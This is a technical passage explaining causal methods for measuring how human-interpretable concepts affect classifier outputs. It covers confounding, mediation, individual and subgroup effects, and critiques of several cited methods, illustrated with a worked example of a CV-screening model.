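When the degree label is unreliable, each group contains some CVs that belong in the other, and the estimate shrinks towards zero. When the senior-title label is unreliable, holding that label fixed removes only part of the confounding. Even when a labeller is right about senior titles 85 per cent of the time, its errors are enough to reverse the sign of the degree's estimated effect.

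Annotators are often unsure of their labels. A well-known collection of 11,788 bird photographs has labels for 312 concepts, such as back colour, and the annotators also recorded whether they were certain, guessing or unable to see the feature. Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, combined the labels and certainty ratings into a seven-step scale. For 112 of the concepts, a network given the photograph predicted the combined ratings better than the bird's species did. This could be because individual ratings are noisy, or because something other than the species influences both the photograph and the rating. The ten concepts with the largest gaps all concern colour, which Bahadori and Heckerman think an image's context can easily distort.

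Labels from another model are cheaper than human ones, but their errors are rarely random. Like the car detectors that responded to roads, a network that labels degrees may learn to rely on senior titles. In the extreme case where it marks a degree exactly when a CV lists a senior title, the plain difference for "degree" is +0.46, which is the title's own effect of +0.50 minus 0.04 due to the real degrees that tend to accompany titles. Overall accuracy doesn't reveal such a pattern. The analyst should compare the predicted labels with human ones within each group, especially in rare combinations such as CVs with a degree and no senior title.

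### Using the class to clean the concepts

Bahadori and Heckerman address both noise and hidden confounding with instrumental variables, a technique from economics and statistics. An instrument is a variable that influences the treatment but is unrelated to the hidden confounder. They use the class, such as the bird's species, as the instrument for the concepts. Their method has three steps:

1. Replace each input's concept value with a prediction from its class, which for bird species is the average value in the species.
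2. Train a network to predict these cleaned values from the input.
3. Train another network to predict the class from the output of the network in step 2.

In a simulation with sample sizes from 100 to a million, the error from confounding remained at every size without the cleaning step. With it, the estimated concepts were closer to the true ones, and they became nearly perfect in large samples when the confounder and the class affected separate parts of the data. On the bird photographs, the method also improved the ranking of concepts and the accuracy of the classifier. The method produces cleaner concept values for a concept bottleneck model or for TCAV, but an analyst still needs another method to estimate a concept's effect on the score of a given classifier.

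The method assumes that the hidden confounder is independent of the class. That may be reasonable for a camera's settings and a bird's species, but it is wrong for the images of bars, where colour is tied to the class, and for the CVs. Suppose recruiters invite applicants at the rates that the first CV model gives as scores. Degrees then appear on 55 per cent of the CVs of invited applicants and on 45 per cent of the others, because invited applicants tend to have senior titles. Replacing each degree label with its class average gives 0.55 and 0.45, which preserves the misleading link between degrees and invitations.

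### Pseudo-concepts

Gao and Chen (2024), in *MCCE*, try to make up for unrecorded concepts with a language model's internal activations. Their Missingness-aware Causal Concept Explainer takes each text's activation vector and removes whatever a linear regression can predict from the recorded concepts. It combines the remainder into "pseudo-concepts". A linear model then uses the recorded concepts and the pseudo-concepts to predict the output of the model being explained. Gao and Chen assume that this output is a linear function of all the concepts and that the activations contain all the necessary information about the unrecorded ones.

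They tested this on CEBaB by hiding one or two of the four concepts. The table gives the ICaCE error, which is the average distance between the predicted change in the model's output and the change measured when an editor rewrote the review, so lower is better. The Causal Proxy Model (CPM) is a language model that learns from pairs of original and edited reviews. MCCE works without such pairs.

| Explained model | Hidden concepts | Regression on recorded concepts | CPM | MCCE |
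|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1 | 1.10 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| BERT | 2 | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 | 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.82 |

MCCE beats the plain regression in every row and performs about as well as CPM. Gao and Chen conclude that the pseudo-concepts reduce the bias from the missing concepts. This is doubtful because the pseudo-concepts are orthogonal to the recorded concepts by construction, and adding orthogonal variables to a least-squares regression leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

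The CVs show the consequence. If only the degree is on record and the activations contain the senior title, the pseudo-concept is R = S − 0.3 − 0.4D, the part of S that D doesn't predict. The regression then finds

f = 0.45 + 0.1D + 0.5R

This reproduces all four scores exactly. It still gives the degree a coefficient of +0.10, the same wrong answer as a regression without R.

The improvement in the table probably has another source. MCCE estimates an effect by predicting the score after the change and subtracting the model's actual score for the original text. A closer fit to each review's score therefore reduces the error even if the coefficients are as biased as before. A test on data with strongly correlated concepts would show whether this is right. Gao and Chen note that they validated the method on a single dataset and chose the number of pseudo-concepts by trial.

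### Reconstructing the confounder from the image

A more ambitious approach reconstructs the confounder. *Identifiable Estimation of Causal Concept Effects under Visual Latent Confounding* presents UnCoVAEr, a variational autoencoder for images in which unlabelled factors influence both the labelled concepts and the outcome. UnCoVAEr learns a representation of these factors from the image, the labelled concepts and the outcome, and the analyst then adjusts for the representation as if it were a recorded confounder. The paper includes a proof that the representation is sufficient for back-door adjustment under what it calls standard assumptions. In tests on handwritten digits and CelebA, UnCoVAEr's estimates were less biased than those of several other methods, including some that adjust for image features or generate counterfactuals.

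The approach depends on the confounder leaving a visible trace in the image. An applicant's age might be recoverable from the dates on a CV, but the approach can't account for a factor that influences which CVs reach the company and leaves no mark on them.

Earlier work on the same idea gives reason for caution about the proofs. The causal effect variational autoencoder (CEVAE) also infers a hidden confounder from measurements related to it. *Towards Principled Causal Effect Estimation by Deep Identifiable Models* (2021) objects that CEVAE's main theorem assumes the model has already recovered the joint distribution of the confounder and all the other variables, after which ordinary adjustment trivially works. *A Critical Look at the Consistency of Causal Estimation* (2021) found in experiments that CEVAE was reliable in some simple settings but gave wrong effects when the hidden variable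 was misspecified or the data were complex.

Proofs that avoid this circularity need specific assumptions about the data. Burauel, Eberhardt and Besserve (2025), in *Controlling for discrete unmeasured confounding in nonlinear causal models*, show that an analyst can detect and correct hidden confounding if the confounder is discrete, such as membership of one of several groups, and the data come from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions transformed by a piecewise linear function. An analyst cannot tell by inspecting a set of CVs whether the process that produced them has this form.

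## Total, direct and mediated concept effects

Suppose that a postgraduate degree helps people win senior posts and that nothing else links the two. Seventy per cent of applicants would have a senior title if they had a degree, and 30 per cent would if they did not. The table of CVs and the company's model, f = 0.3 + 0.5S − 0.1D, are the same as before. If everyone earned a degree, the average score would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.55. If nobody did, it would be 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Earning a degree therefore raises the score by 0.10 on average.

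The effect was −0.10 when age explained why degrees and titles go together, and it is +0.10 here. The CVs and scores are identical in the two cases, so the sign changes only because the causal graph is different. ConExp, the plain difference in scores between CVs with and without a degree, is +0.10 in both cases, so it gives the correct effect only in this one.

The total effect of +0.10 is the sum of a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.20. The model subtracts 0.10 from the score for the degree itself. But degrees also raise the share of applicants with a senior title by 40 percentage points, and a senior title adds 0.5 to the score, so the mediated effect is 0.40 × 0.5 = +0.20.

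### Four effects of one degree

Let f(d, s) be the score that an applicant's CV would get with degree value d and title value s, and let S(d) be the title that the same applicant would have with degree value d. Averaging over applicants gives four effects:

total effect = E[f(1, S(1))] − E[f(0, S(0))]

controlled direct effect at s = E[f(1, s)] − E[f(0, s)]

natural direct effect = E[f(1, S(0))] − E[f(0, S(0))]

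natural indirect effect = E[f(0, S(1))] − E[f(0, S(0))]

To measure the total effect, the analyst changes the degree and lets the title change with it. For the controlled direct effect, the analyst changes the degree but gives every applicant the same title s. For the natural direct effect, the analyst adds a degree to each CV but keeps the title the applicant would have had without it. For the natural indirect effect, the analyst leaves the degree off but gives the applicant the title they would have had with one.

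The natural effects come from epidemiology. According to *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), Robins and Greenland defined the "pure direct effect" in 1992 to address questions such as how much of the heart benefit of quitting smoking does not pass through blood pressure. In *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001), Pearl kept their definition and called the effect natural. He describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which helps them only in combination with aspirin. The drug's natural direct effect on this patient is zero, because they take no aspirin without the drug, but its controlled direct effect with aspirin is positive.

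The table gives the effects of the degree in both CV models when degrees lead to senior titles. In the second model, f = 0.3 + 0.5S + 0.2D − 0.3SD, the degree helps only applicants without a senior title.

| Effect of the degree | First CV model | Second CV model |
|---|---|---|
| Total | +0.10 | +0.19 |
| Controlled direct, no senior title | −0.10 | +0.20 |
| Controlled direct, senior title | −0.10 | −0.10 |
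| Natural direct | −0.10 | +0.11 |
| Natural indirect | +0.20 | +0.20 |

In the first model, the natural effects add up to the total. In the second they add up to 0.31, which is 0.12 more than the total, because neither includes the 0.3 that the model subtracts when a degree brings a title and both appear on the CV (0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12). Pearl shows that the natural effects always add up to the total in linear models. In general, the total equals the natural direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here, if degree holders kept the degree on their CVs but had the careers they would have had without it, their scores would fall by 0.08, so the total is 0.11 + 0.08 = 0.19.

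The share of the effect that passes through the title is about 105 per cent (0.20/0.19) or about 42 per cent (0.08/0.19), depending on whether the CV lists the degree while the title changes. Reporting a single "proportion mediated" means choosing one of these conditions.

Researchers also apply these formulas to units inside a network to find where it processes something. That is a different question, because those mediators are parts of the model, not of its input.

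### One name, two quantities

Goyal et al. and Toker et al. both use the name CaCE, but they apply the do-operator to different structural models. For the degree in the first CV model, the effects they calculate would have opposite signs.

Goyal and colleagues overwrite one concept and leave the others alone, so applicants without a degree keep the title S(0) and applicants with a degree keep S(1). This gives a direct effect averaged over applicants' actual titles. In the second CV model, that effect is the +0.05 calculated earlier.

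Toker and colleagues also recompute the concepts that depend on the changed one. In one of their examples, a male nurse in a psychiatric department becomes a woman, and her department, recomputed from the equations, becomes intensive care. The difference between the model's outputs for the two interviews is the total effect of the change for that nurse.

An analyst who followed Goyal and colleagues would report a CaCE of −0.10 for the degree, and one who followed Toker and colleagues would report +0.10. Both would be correct for the quantity they computed. The ambiguity also affects how researchers score explanation methods. Some methods look for a second text that matches the original in every concept except the one of interest. On the CVs, such a method would correctly find a direct effect of −0.10, but it would have an error of 0.20 if researchers scored it against the total effect.

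### How gender reaches the hiring label

Toker and colleagues' CV-screening data show how much the two quantities can differ. Their equations sort applicants into "not recommended", "potential hire" and "recommended" based on education, work experience, certificates and volunteering. Gender appears only in the equation for education, where being male adds 0.4 of a level before rounding. Education then influences experience, certificates and socioeconomic status, and through them the label.

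The table applies these equations to one invented applicant, a Black woman in the 33–44 age group. The noise terms are arbitrary and stay the same in every column.

| Concept | Original | Only gender changed | Change passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | woman | man | man |
| Education | bachelor's | bachelor's | master's |
| Work experience | 6–10 years | 6–10 years | 11–25 years |
| Certificates | no | no | yes |
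| Hiring label | potential hire | potential hire | recommended |

For education, the woman's value is 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which rounds to a bachelor's degree, and the man's is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which rounds to a master's. The extra level of education then raises the man's values for experience, certificates and the label above their rounding thresholds. For other noise terms, changing gender has no effect.

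Gender therefore has a nonzero total effect on the label but a direct effect of exactly zero. A classifier can still respond to gender directly, because GPT-4o writes each personal statement from the full list of concepts, including gender. The scores below are Toker and colleagues' totals of the absolute changes in class probabilities, and the last row gives the ratio of the two scores.

| | True effect | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o |
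|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.369 | 0.432 | 0.398 | 0.361 | 0.283 | 0.208 |
| Education | 1.357 | 1.297 | 1.143 | 0.799 | 0.437 | 0.679 |
| Gender ÷ education | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.31 |

GPT-4o has the lowest score for gender, but it also responds only half as strongly to education as the true label does. Its response to gender is typical relative to its response to education, so the figures do little to support Toker and colleagues' conjecture that post-training made the model less sensitive to demographic concepts. As with race and department in the nurse interviews, the two concepts are also mixed. Part of the gender score comes from education, because some of the men in the counterfactual texts have more education than the women they replace.

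Llama-3.1 has the highest ratio, but its scores vary little between concepts here too, from 0.283 to 0.437, so the high ratio may not be specific to gender. Toker and colleagues could separate the direct response to gender from the part that comes through education by changing gender alone, as in the middle column of the table above, and having GPT-4o write the statement again.

### What to hold fixed

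To estimate a total effect, the analyst holds fixed whatever influences both the concept and the score, and lets the concept's consequences vary with it. Adjusting for a consequence removes part of the effect. In an example where degrees lead to senior titles, the total effect of a degree is +0.10, but comparing CVs with equal titles gives −0.10. Adjusting for a salary that rises with the title would also remove some of the effect.

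Conditioning on a collider biases the estimate in a different way. Suppose the company stores only CVs that list a degree or a senior title. Both concepts affect whether a CV is archived, so being in the archive is a collider. Every archived CV without a degree has a senior title and scores 0.8, while those with a degree still average 0.55. The difference in average scores is −0.25, which is neither the total effect nor the direct effect.

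To estimate a direct effect, the analyst holds the mediators fixed, but this can open a new path between the concept and the score if something unrecorded influences both a mediator and the score. Suppose half of all applicants write well, with or without a degree, and good writing adds 0.2 to the score. Suppose also that people get a senior title if they have a degree or write well. Among applicants with a senior title, everyone without a degree writes well, but only half of those with one do. Comparing these two groups adds a −0.10 difference due to writing to the degree's direct effect of −0.10, so the estimate is twice the true effect.

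### Audits, debugging and forecasts

An audit for discrimination usually needs to measure the direct effect. Pearl quotes a US appeals court that asked in 1996 whether an employer would have acted in the same way had the employee been of a different race, age or sex and "everything else had been the same". An audit that reports only total effects can miss a penalty. If degrees raised the share of senior titles by 20 points instead of 40, the degree's total effect would be 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0, but the model would still subtract 0.1 from the score of every CV that lists a degree.

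A direct effect depends on which other concepts the auditor lists. In an earlier example, a woman's first name lowered the score by 0.01, and a career break for childcare, which a fifth of the women's CVs mention, lowered it by a further 0.10. If the auditor lists "career break" as a separate concept, the direct effect of gender is −0.01 and the total effect is −0.03. Otherwise, the break counts as part of how a CV conveys gender, and the direct effect is also −0.03. An employer could therefore make a model look fairer by adding concepts to the list.

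Hiding a concept from the model removes its direct effect and leaves the indirect effect. Pearl's example is a rule against asking applicants about their gender, under which any remaining preference comes from qualifications. If the company deleted degrees from all CVs, so that every CV read like one without a degree, the first CV model would no longer subtract anything for a degree. The senior titles would remain, and the average advantage of having earned a degree would grow from 0.10 to 0.20.

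Someone debugging the model needs controlled direct effects, preferably at several values of the other concepts. The second CV model adds 0.20 for a degree on some CVs and subtracts 0.10 on others, and the average of +0.05 doesn't show this difference. Direct effects also carry over better to new populations. Pearl's example is a contraceptive pill that might cause blood clots directly but also prevents pregnancies, which themselves cause clots. The pill's total effect depends on how many women would otherwise become pregnant, but its direct effect does not. Similarly, the first CV model would still subtract 0.10 for a degree if the company began recruiting in a country where degrees rarely lead to promotion.

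Which effect to use in a forecast depends on what will change. If the government pays for more people to study, and their careers benefit as other people's have, the total effect of +0.10 predicts how much their scores will change. If a careers adviser tells applicants to leave their degrees off their CVs, the direct effect predicts the change in their scores. The total effect is harder to obtain because it requires facts about careers that running the model does not provide.

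### What natural effects take for granted

Researchers cannot measure a natural direct effect in a medical trial just by assigning treatments at random. They would have to observe how much aspirin each patient takes without the drug and then give the same patient the drug with exactly that much aspirin. Pearl credits Robins and Greenland with this explanation.

Estimating the effect from group averages instead takes an assumption. Among applicants who are alike in their recorded characteristics, the score that a CV would get with a given degree and title must be unrelated to the title that the applicant would have had without the degree. Suppose that a model reacts to a degree only if the CV also has a senior title. It then subtracts 0.3 from boastful CVs and adds 0.1 to modest ones, and half of all applicants are boastful. The controlled direct effect is −0.10 with a title and 0 without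 one. Without a degree, 30 per cent of applicants would have a title:

| Who would have a title without a degree | Natural direct effect |
|---|---|
| boastful and modest applicants equally often | −0.03 |
| only boastful applicants | −0.09 |
| only modest applicants | +0.03 |

An experiment that assigned both degrees and titles at random would produce the same averages in all three cases. Pearl's assumption holds if the background causes in all the equations are independent of each other, or if the analyst records the characteristic that links them, which here is writing style. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* describes Pearl's requirements as stronger assumptions about counterfactuals.

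*Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) raises the objection that a natural direct effect has empirical meaning only if it is clear how to carry out the intervention. It is hard to see how a person could earn a degree and have the career of someone without one. The objection is much weaker for a classifier, because the intervention is on the CV. An analyst can take the CVs of applicants without a degree, whose job titles are by definition S(0), add a degree and run the model again. If nothing confounds the degree, these applicants are representative of all applicants, and the average change is the natural direct effect. This requires no assumption about writing style, but the edit must change nothing else.

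A harder problem arises when the mediators influence each other. An example from Toker and colleagues' data is the part of gender's effect on the label that passes through education and then experience, excluding education's own influence on the label. Computing it would require giving the same applicant a master's degree when determining experience and a bachelor's degree when determining the label. Pearl shows that the effect along a path of this shape cannot be identified from data, even without hidden confounders. Toker and colleagues could compute it because they know every noise term, but a company with real applicants could not. The company could still treat education, experience and the other mediators as one group and estimate gender's direct effect and its effect through the group.

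### Explanations that include a concept graph

Total and mediated effects require a causal graph of the concepts, and some explanation methods include one. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) trains a small structural causal model to imitate a classifier. One network reads the input and predicts a background value for each concept. The model then computes each concept from its background value and the concepts that influence it, in order from causes to effects, and finally computes the classifier's score. The weights on the graph's arrows are the same for all inputs in one version and vary with the input in another.

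Moreira and colleagues tested the method on a classifier that recognises warblers in bird photographs and on fraud detectors for online shops. They measured fidelity, which is 100 per cent minus the average error in reproducing the classifier's score. The table gives the results for the neural-network classifiers.

| Explainer | Birds | Fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DiConStruct, same weights for all inputs | 94.3% | 96.6% |
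| DiConStruct, weights that vary with the input | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck model trained to imitate | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Ordinary network trained to imitate | 96.3% | 97.9% |

Moreira and colleagues acknowledge that the version with varying weights does best because it receives the classifier's score as an input. Its fidelity is therefore weak evidence that the concepts explain the score. DiConStruct does have a practical advantage over replacing the classifier with a concept bottleneck model. At a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the bottleneck model detected only 67 per cent of warblers, while the original classifier detected 79 per cent.

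High fidelity also doesn't show that the graph is right. On the CVs, a graph in which degrees lead to titles and one in which titles lead to degrees reproduce every score equally well. Moreira and colleagues obtained their graphs with three causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns in the data, and forbade arrows leading out of the score. For the CVs, that rule fixes the direction of the arrows between the concepts and the score, but not of the arrow between degree and title. An algorithm can direct that arrow only with further assumptions, for example about the distribution of the noise.

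Moreira and colleagues call their measure of a concept's influence the "total concept effect", but the calculation they describe gives a direct effect, because it sets one concept, keeps the predicted values of all the others and recomputes the score. In the CV example, the result would be −0.10 whichever way the arrow between degree and title pointed, so the graph that the user sees would show a route from degrees to titles to scores that the reported number leaves out.

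In *CHIME*, Biswas, Corti and colleagues (2022) rely on people to supply the concepts. Biswas's master's thesis of the same name describes the steps. Crowd workers name what they see in the parts of an image that a saliency map highlights. A causal discovery algorithm then connects these concepts in a graph. The method uses the graph to compute the effects of interventions and how much of one concept's effect passes through another. Biswas tested the method on two image classifiers, partly by planting biases and checking whether the explanations revealed them, and reports evidence that the explanations reflected the concepts behind the predictions. Planting a bias is a good way to test whether a method finds a concept that the classifier uses, but it doesn't test the graph's arrows between concepts, on which the mediated effects depend.

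## Effects for single inputs and for subgroups

The average effect of a degree is of little use to a rejected applicant who wants to know how her own degree affected her score. Abraham and colleagues consider this the most practical kind of question about a model, because it concerns the model's output for an actual input. They answer it with the individual causal concept effect (ICaCE).

### One dinner, many possible reviews

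Let u stand for the circumstances behind one restaurant review, such as what happened at the dinner and who the diner is. The diner wrote the review x_u, in which the concept C has the value c. The individual effect of changing C to c′ is

ICaCE(f, x_u, c′) = E[f(X) | do(C = c′, U = u)] − f(x_u)

The term after the minus sign is not random, because the review already exists and the classifier always gives it the same score. In the term before the minus sign, the circumstances and the new concept value are fixed, but the text can vary. After the same dinner with worse food, the same diner could have written many different reviews, and E averages the classifier's scores over them.

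The definition therefore compares an average with a single text. Suppose the classifier would give reviews of this dinner 3.8 stars on average, but gives the diner's actual review 3.4. If reviews of the same dinner with bad food would average 2.6, the ICaCE of bad food is −0.8, although bad food lowers the average rating for this dinner by 1.2. "Changing" the food to the value it already has would give an ICaCE of +0.4 instead of zero. These discrepancies cancel over many reviews.

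Toker and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing every background cause, including those that shape the wording. Only one counterfactual text is then possible, so the expectation is over a single value. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) similarly assigns each review two background values, u and v, and keeps both in the counterfactual. In practice, Abraham and colleagues replace the expectation with one edited review and take the difference between the classifier's scores for the original and edited reviews.

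### Abduction, action, prediction

Pearl's procedure for computing a counterfactual has three steps. Abraham and colleagues use a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", which has a rating of four stars. Here is how the procedure would find out what would have happened if the lobster had been bad:

1. Abduction: infer the background causes from the evidence. The diner liked the decor, met a rude waiter and writes in clipped phrases. Nobody can tell from the review how noisy the room was, what the bill came to or who else was at the table.
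2. Action: set the food to negative and keep the rest of the background.
3. Prediction: write the review that this diner would then have written, and run the classifier on it. In the toy example, the lobster becomes "terrible", the decor and the waiter stay as they were, and the rating is two stars.

Abduction usually leaves several possible backgrounds, which can lead to different counterfactual reviews. For example, the room may have been loud, and the diner may have forgiven the noise because the lobster was so good. If the lobster had been bad, she might have complained about the noise too. CEBaB's edits exclude this possibility because its editors had to change one aspect and leave everything else alone.

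Toker and colleagues can skip the inference because they recorded the background of each text and had GPT-4o write without random sampling. With sampling, the random choice of each word would be another background cause, one they could neither record nor hold fixed, and they report that the counterfactual often becomes an entirely new story. As alternatives, they suggest generating several counterfactuals and averaging the scores, which estimates the expectation in Abraham and colleagues' definition, or using special decoding methods that control the randomness.

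### Two edits with the same goal

Several counterfactual texts can be equally correct because a concept value covers many situations. For example, "inedible" and "a little bland" both count as negative for food. CEBaB contains 176 pairs of edits that start from the same review and have the same goal but differ in wording. Crowdworkers rated the texts, and in 132 pairs both texts had a majority rating. In most of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at most one star. Abraham and colleagues conclude that editing adds some noise but has little effect on the final rating.

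One star is large relative to typical individual effects. Removing praise of the service from a review lowers its rating by 0.53 stars on average, and turning complaints about noise into praise raises it by 0.72. Some of the disagreement within pairs probably comes from the raters, not the edits. Because the ratings come from people, they also don't measure how much a model's ICaCE depends on the choice of edit. Running BERT on both texts in each of the 176 pairs would measure that.

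An edit sometimes changes far more than its target. One review in CEBaB reads "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and has a negative label for ambiance. An editor rewrote it to hide the diner's opinion of the ambiance, and the result reads "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" The majority rating rises from one star to five. The individual effect of removing the criticism of the ambiance is therefore four stars, while the average effect of that change is 0.91.

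An average over many pairs is much less sensitive to such accidents. If wording alone moved ratings with a standard deviation of 0.7 stars, the average over the 898 pairs in which the food goes from negative to positive would have a standard error of 0.02 stars. The estimate for a single review would still have an uncertainty of 0.7 stars, which an analyst could reduce only by collecting more counterfactuals of that review.

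### An average of zero

Averaging also removes real differences. Suppose the company uses a third CV model:

f = 0.3 + 0.3S − 0.2D + 0.4SD

| Senior title | Score without a degree | Score with a degree | Effect of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| yes | 0.6 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

Half of the CVs list a senior title, and the degree's effects on the two halves cancel, so the CaCE of the degree is zero. A model that ignores degrees also has a CaCE of zero.

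*Beyond Conditional Average Effects* (Kawakami and Tian, 2026) splits an average effect into a positive part and a negative part. The positive part is the average of the individual effects over all units, with negative effects set to zero. The negative part is the average size of the negative effects over all units, with positive effects set to zero. The average effect is the positive part minus the negative part. For the degree, both parts are 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, while for a model that ignores degrees, both are zero.

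An analyst with a counterfactual for every CV can compute the two parts directly. Kawakami and Tian's method needs only the distributions of scores with and without the concept. Suppose the analyst lists a degree on a random half of the CVs, removes it from the rest and doesn't record titles. Without a degree, the scores are split evenly between 0.3 and 0.6, and with one, between 0.1 and 0.8. If degrees never change the order of the CVs by score, the CVs that score 0.3 without a degree would score 0.1 with one, and those that score 0.6 would score 0.8. The method then recovers 0.1 for each part.

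The method depends on the assumption about order. If a degree instead moved CVs without a senior title from 0.3 to 0.6 and those with one from 0.6 to 0.3, the scores with and without a degree would have the same distribution. The method would return zero for both parts, although each is 0.15. Kawakami and Tian give bounds for cases where the assumption may be false, and in this example the bounds are 0 and 0.15.

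Toker and colleagues use two scores, and opposite effects cancel out in only one of them. To rank concepts by importance, they average the effects over inputs and then take absolute values, which would give the degree a score of zero and rank it last. To measure a model's sensitivity, they take absolute values for each input and then average. This would give the degree a score of 0.4, the sum of a 0.2 change in each of two classes.

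The sensitivity score has the opposite weakness, because random errors don't cancel out in it either. Suppose a model ignores a concept, but incidental changes in wording shift its probabilities with a standard deviation of 0.05. With two classes, the concept still gets a sensitivity of about 0.08. A noise floor like this may be why Llama-3.1 had almost the same score, between 0.22 and 0.23, for race, gender and age in the nurse interviews.

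### Conditional concept effects

A conditional concept effect is the average effect among inputs that share a feature z:

E[f(I(1)) − f(I(0)) | Z = z]

I(1) and I(0) are the versions of an input with and without the concept. In the third CV model, the degree's conditional effect is +0.2 for CVs with a senior title and −0.2 for the others. The average of these effects, weighted by group size, is the CaCE. The concept shouldn't change the feature that defines the groups. For example, if degrees lead to senior titles, adding a degree can move an applicant from one group to the other.

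Here the title fully determines the degree's effect, so the conditional effect is also the individual effect for every CV in the group. This is unusual. Kawakami and Tian give an example in which the conditional effect is 1 but each individual's effect is 1 + U, where U varies from person to person with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The group benefits on average, but the treatment harms about 16 per cent of its members. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) therefore warn, in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, against reading a conditional effect as an individual one.

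Groups with different outcomes need not have different treatment effects, so a large gap in scores between two kinds of input is not evidence that a concept affects them differently. In the first CV model, CVs with a senior title score 0.5 higher than the others, but a degree lowers the score by 0.10 in both groups.

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use one quantity, the probability of sufficiency, to compute explanations for single images, subgroups and whole datasets. This is the probability that adding a concept would produce a given prediction, among inputs that have neither the concept nor that prediction. Suppose the company invites everyone who scores above 0.7. In the third model, no CV without a degree reaches that score, and adding a degree would lift those with a senior title to 0.8. The probability of sufficiency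 is 100 per cent for CVs with a senior title, zero for those without one and 30 per cent overall. It doesn't reflect the fact that a degree lowers the scores of the other 70 per cent, because the company rejects them either way. Bjøru and colleagues demonstrated the method on classifiers of CelebA portraits. When the causal model of the concepts is only partly known, they can report a range of probabilities.

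*OCCAM* (2026) also builds general explanations from individual effects. The method removes one concept at a time from an image, records how the classifier's scores change, and combines the results across images to find stable links between concepts and classes. A concept that raises the score in some images and lowers it in others might not count as stable, even though the classifier relies on it. The method also measures a concept's effect only on images that already contain it.

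### Comparisons that change two things

Goyal and colleagues illustrate individual effects with two portraits of people wearing glasses. A generative model redrew each face without the glasses. For one portrait, the classifier's probability that the person was a woman fell from 0.88 to 0.40, an effect of 0.48. For the other, it fell from 0.94 to 0.92, an effect of 0.02.

The numbers come from two different classifiers, so they don't show that glasses matter for one face and not for the other. The first classifier was trained on data in which 95 per cent of the women and 5 per cent of the men wore glasses. For the second, the shares were 60 and 40 per cent. Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference in effect to this bias, which is plausible, but the faces differ too. Running both classifiers on both pairs of pictures would separate the two influences. We also can't tell whether 0.48 is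 typical of the first classifier, since the averages they report for portraits are for blonde hair.

A similar problem can create an apparent interaction where none exists. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes such a case in tests of language models that make decisions about people. In hiring, the effect of an applicant's race seemed to depend on the wording of the instructions, but this interaction disappeared when the researchers compared the wordings on the same applications. The estimates were then −0.01 and −0.02, with intervals between −0.08 and +0.06. In the third CV model, for example, the effect of a degree would seem to depend on the wording if one wording came mostly with CVs that list a senior title and another with CVs that don't.

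A curved response can also create false differences between subgroups. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) analyses how the concreteness of items affects people's responses when a recommender system decides who sees which items. If the response to concreteness is curved, the effect of a small increase depends on how concrete the item already is. People who prefer concrete items see more of them, so the effect appears to depend on preference even when it doesn't. The difference disappears if the analyst compares people who saw equally concrete items.

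Years of experience on a CV could work the same way. Suppose that going from one year to two adds 0.10 to any score, while going from ten to eleven adds 0.01. An extra year will then seem to matter more for engineers than for managers if the engineers have less experience, even though the model doesn't use the applicant's field.

### Why a linear S-learner treats every input alike

One method that Abraham and colleagues test, the S-learner, uses logistic regression to predict the model's output from the concept labels. To estimate the effect for a single input, it changes one label and subtracts the old prediction from the new one.

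If the regression were linear and had no interaction terms, this would give every input exactly the same effect. For a CV, the prediction would be a + bS + cD, and adding a degree would change it by c, whatever the job title. Fitted to the four kinds of CV in the third model, the regression gives

0.24 + 0.5S + 0 × D

The regression therefore estimates an effect of zero for every CV, when the true effects are −0.2 and +0.2. More CVs of the same kinds would not help, because the formula cannot represent an effect that depends on the title. Adding the product SD as an input to the regression solves the problem here, but the number of possible products grows quickly with the number of concepts.

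A logistic regression adds the constant on the log-odds scale, so the estimated effects vary with the input's starting probability. A concept that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.50 by 0.23 and a probability of 0.90 by only 0.06. This variation comes from the shape of the logistic curve, which doesn't depend on how the model uses the concepts. With two classes, a concept's estimated effect cannot be positive for one input and negative for another. In the third CV model, logistic regression also gives the degree a coefficient of exactly zero.

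### Searching for subgroups

Analysts who look for interactions often test many of them. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* reports twelve tests of whether the gap between demographic groups in hiring, lending and medical triage changed when the task was to rank applications rather than rate them. If no such interaction existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result with p below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹² = 46 per cent.

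The researchers therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results that pass. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × k/12, where k is its position in the list. That result and all those before it pass. If only one result is to pass, its p-value must be 0.0042 or less. None of the twelve passed, so the evidence for any single interaction was weak, but this does not show that all twelve were zero.

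Choosing a subgroup because its effect looks large also exaggerates the effect. Suppose a degree has no effect for any CV, and each estimated individual effect has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2. An analyst divides 500 CVs into 20 subgroups of 25. The average effect in each subgroup has a standard error of 0.04, and the highest of the 20 averages will be about +0.07 by chance. Bi and colleagues point out that ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this selection when an analyst uses the same data to find a subgroup and to evaluate it.

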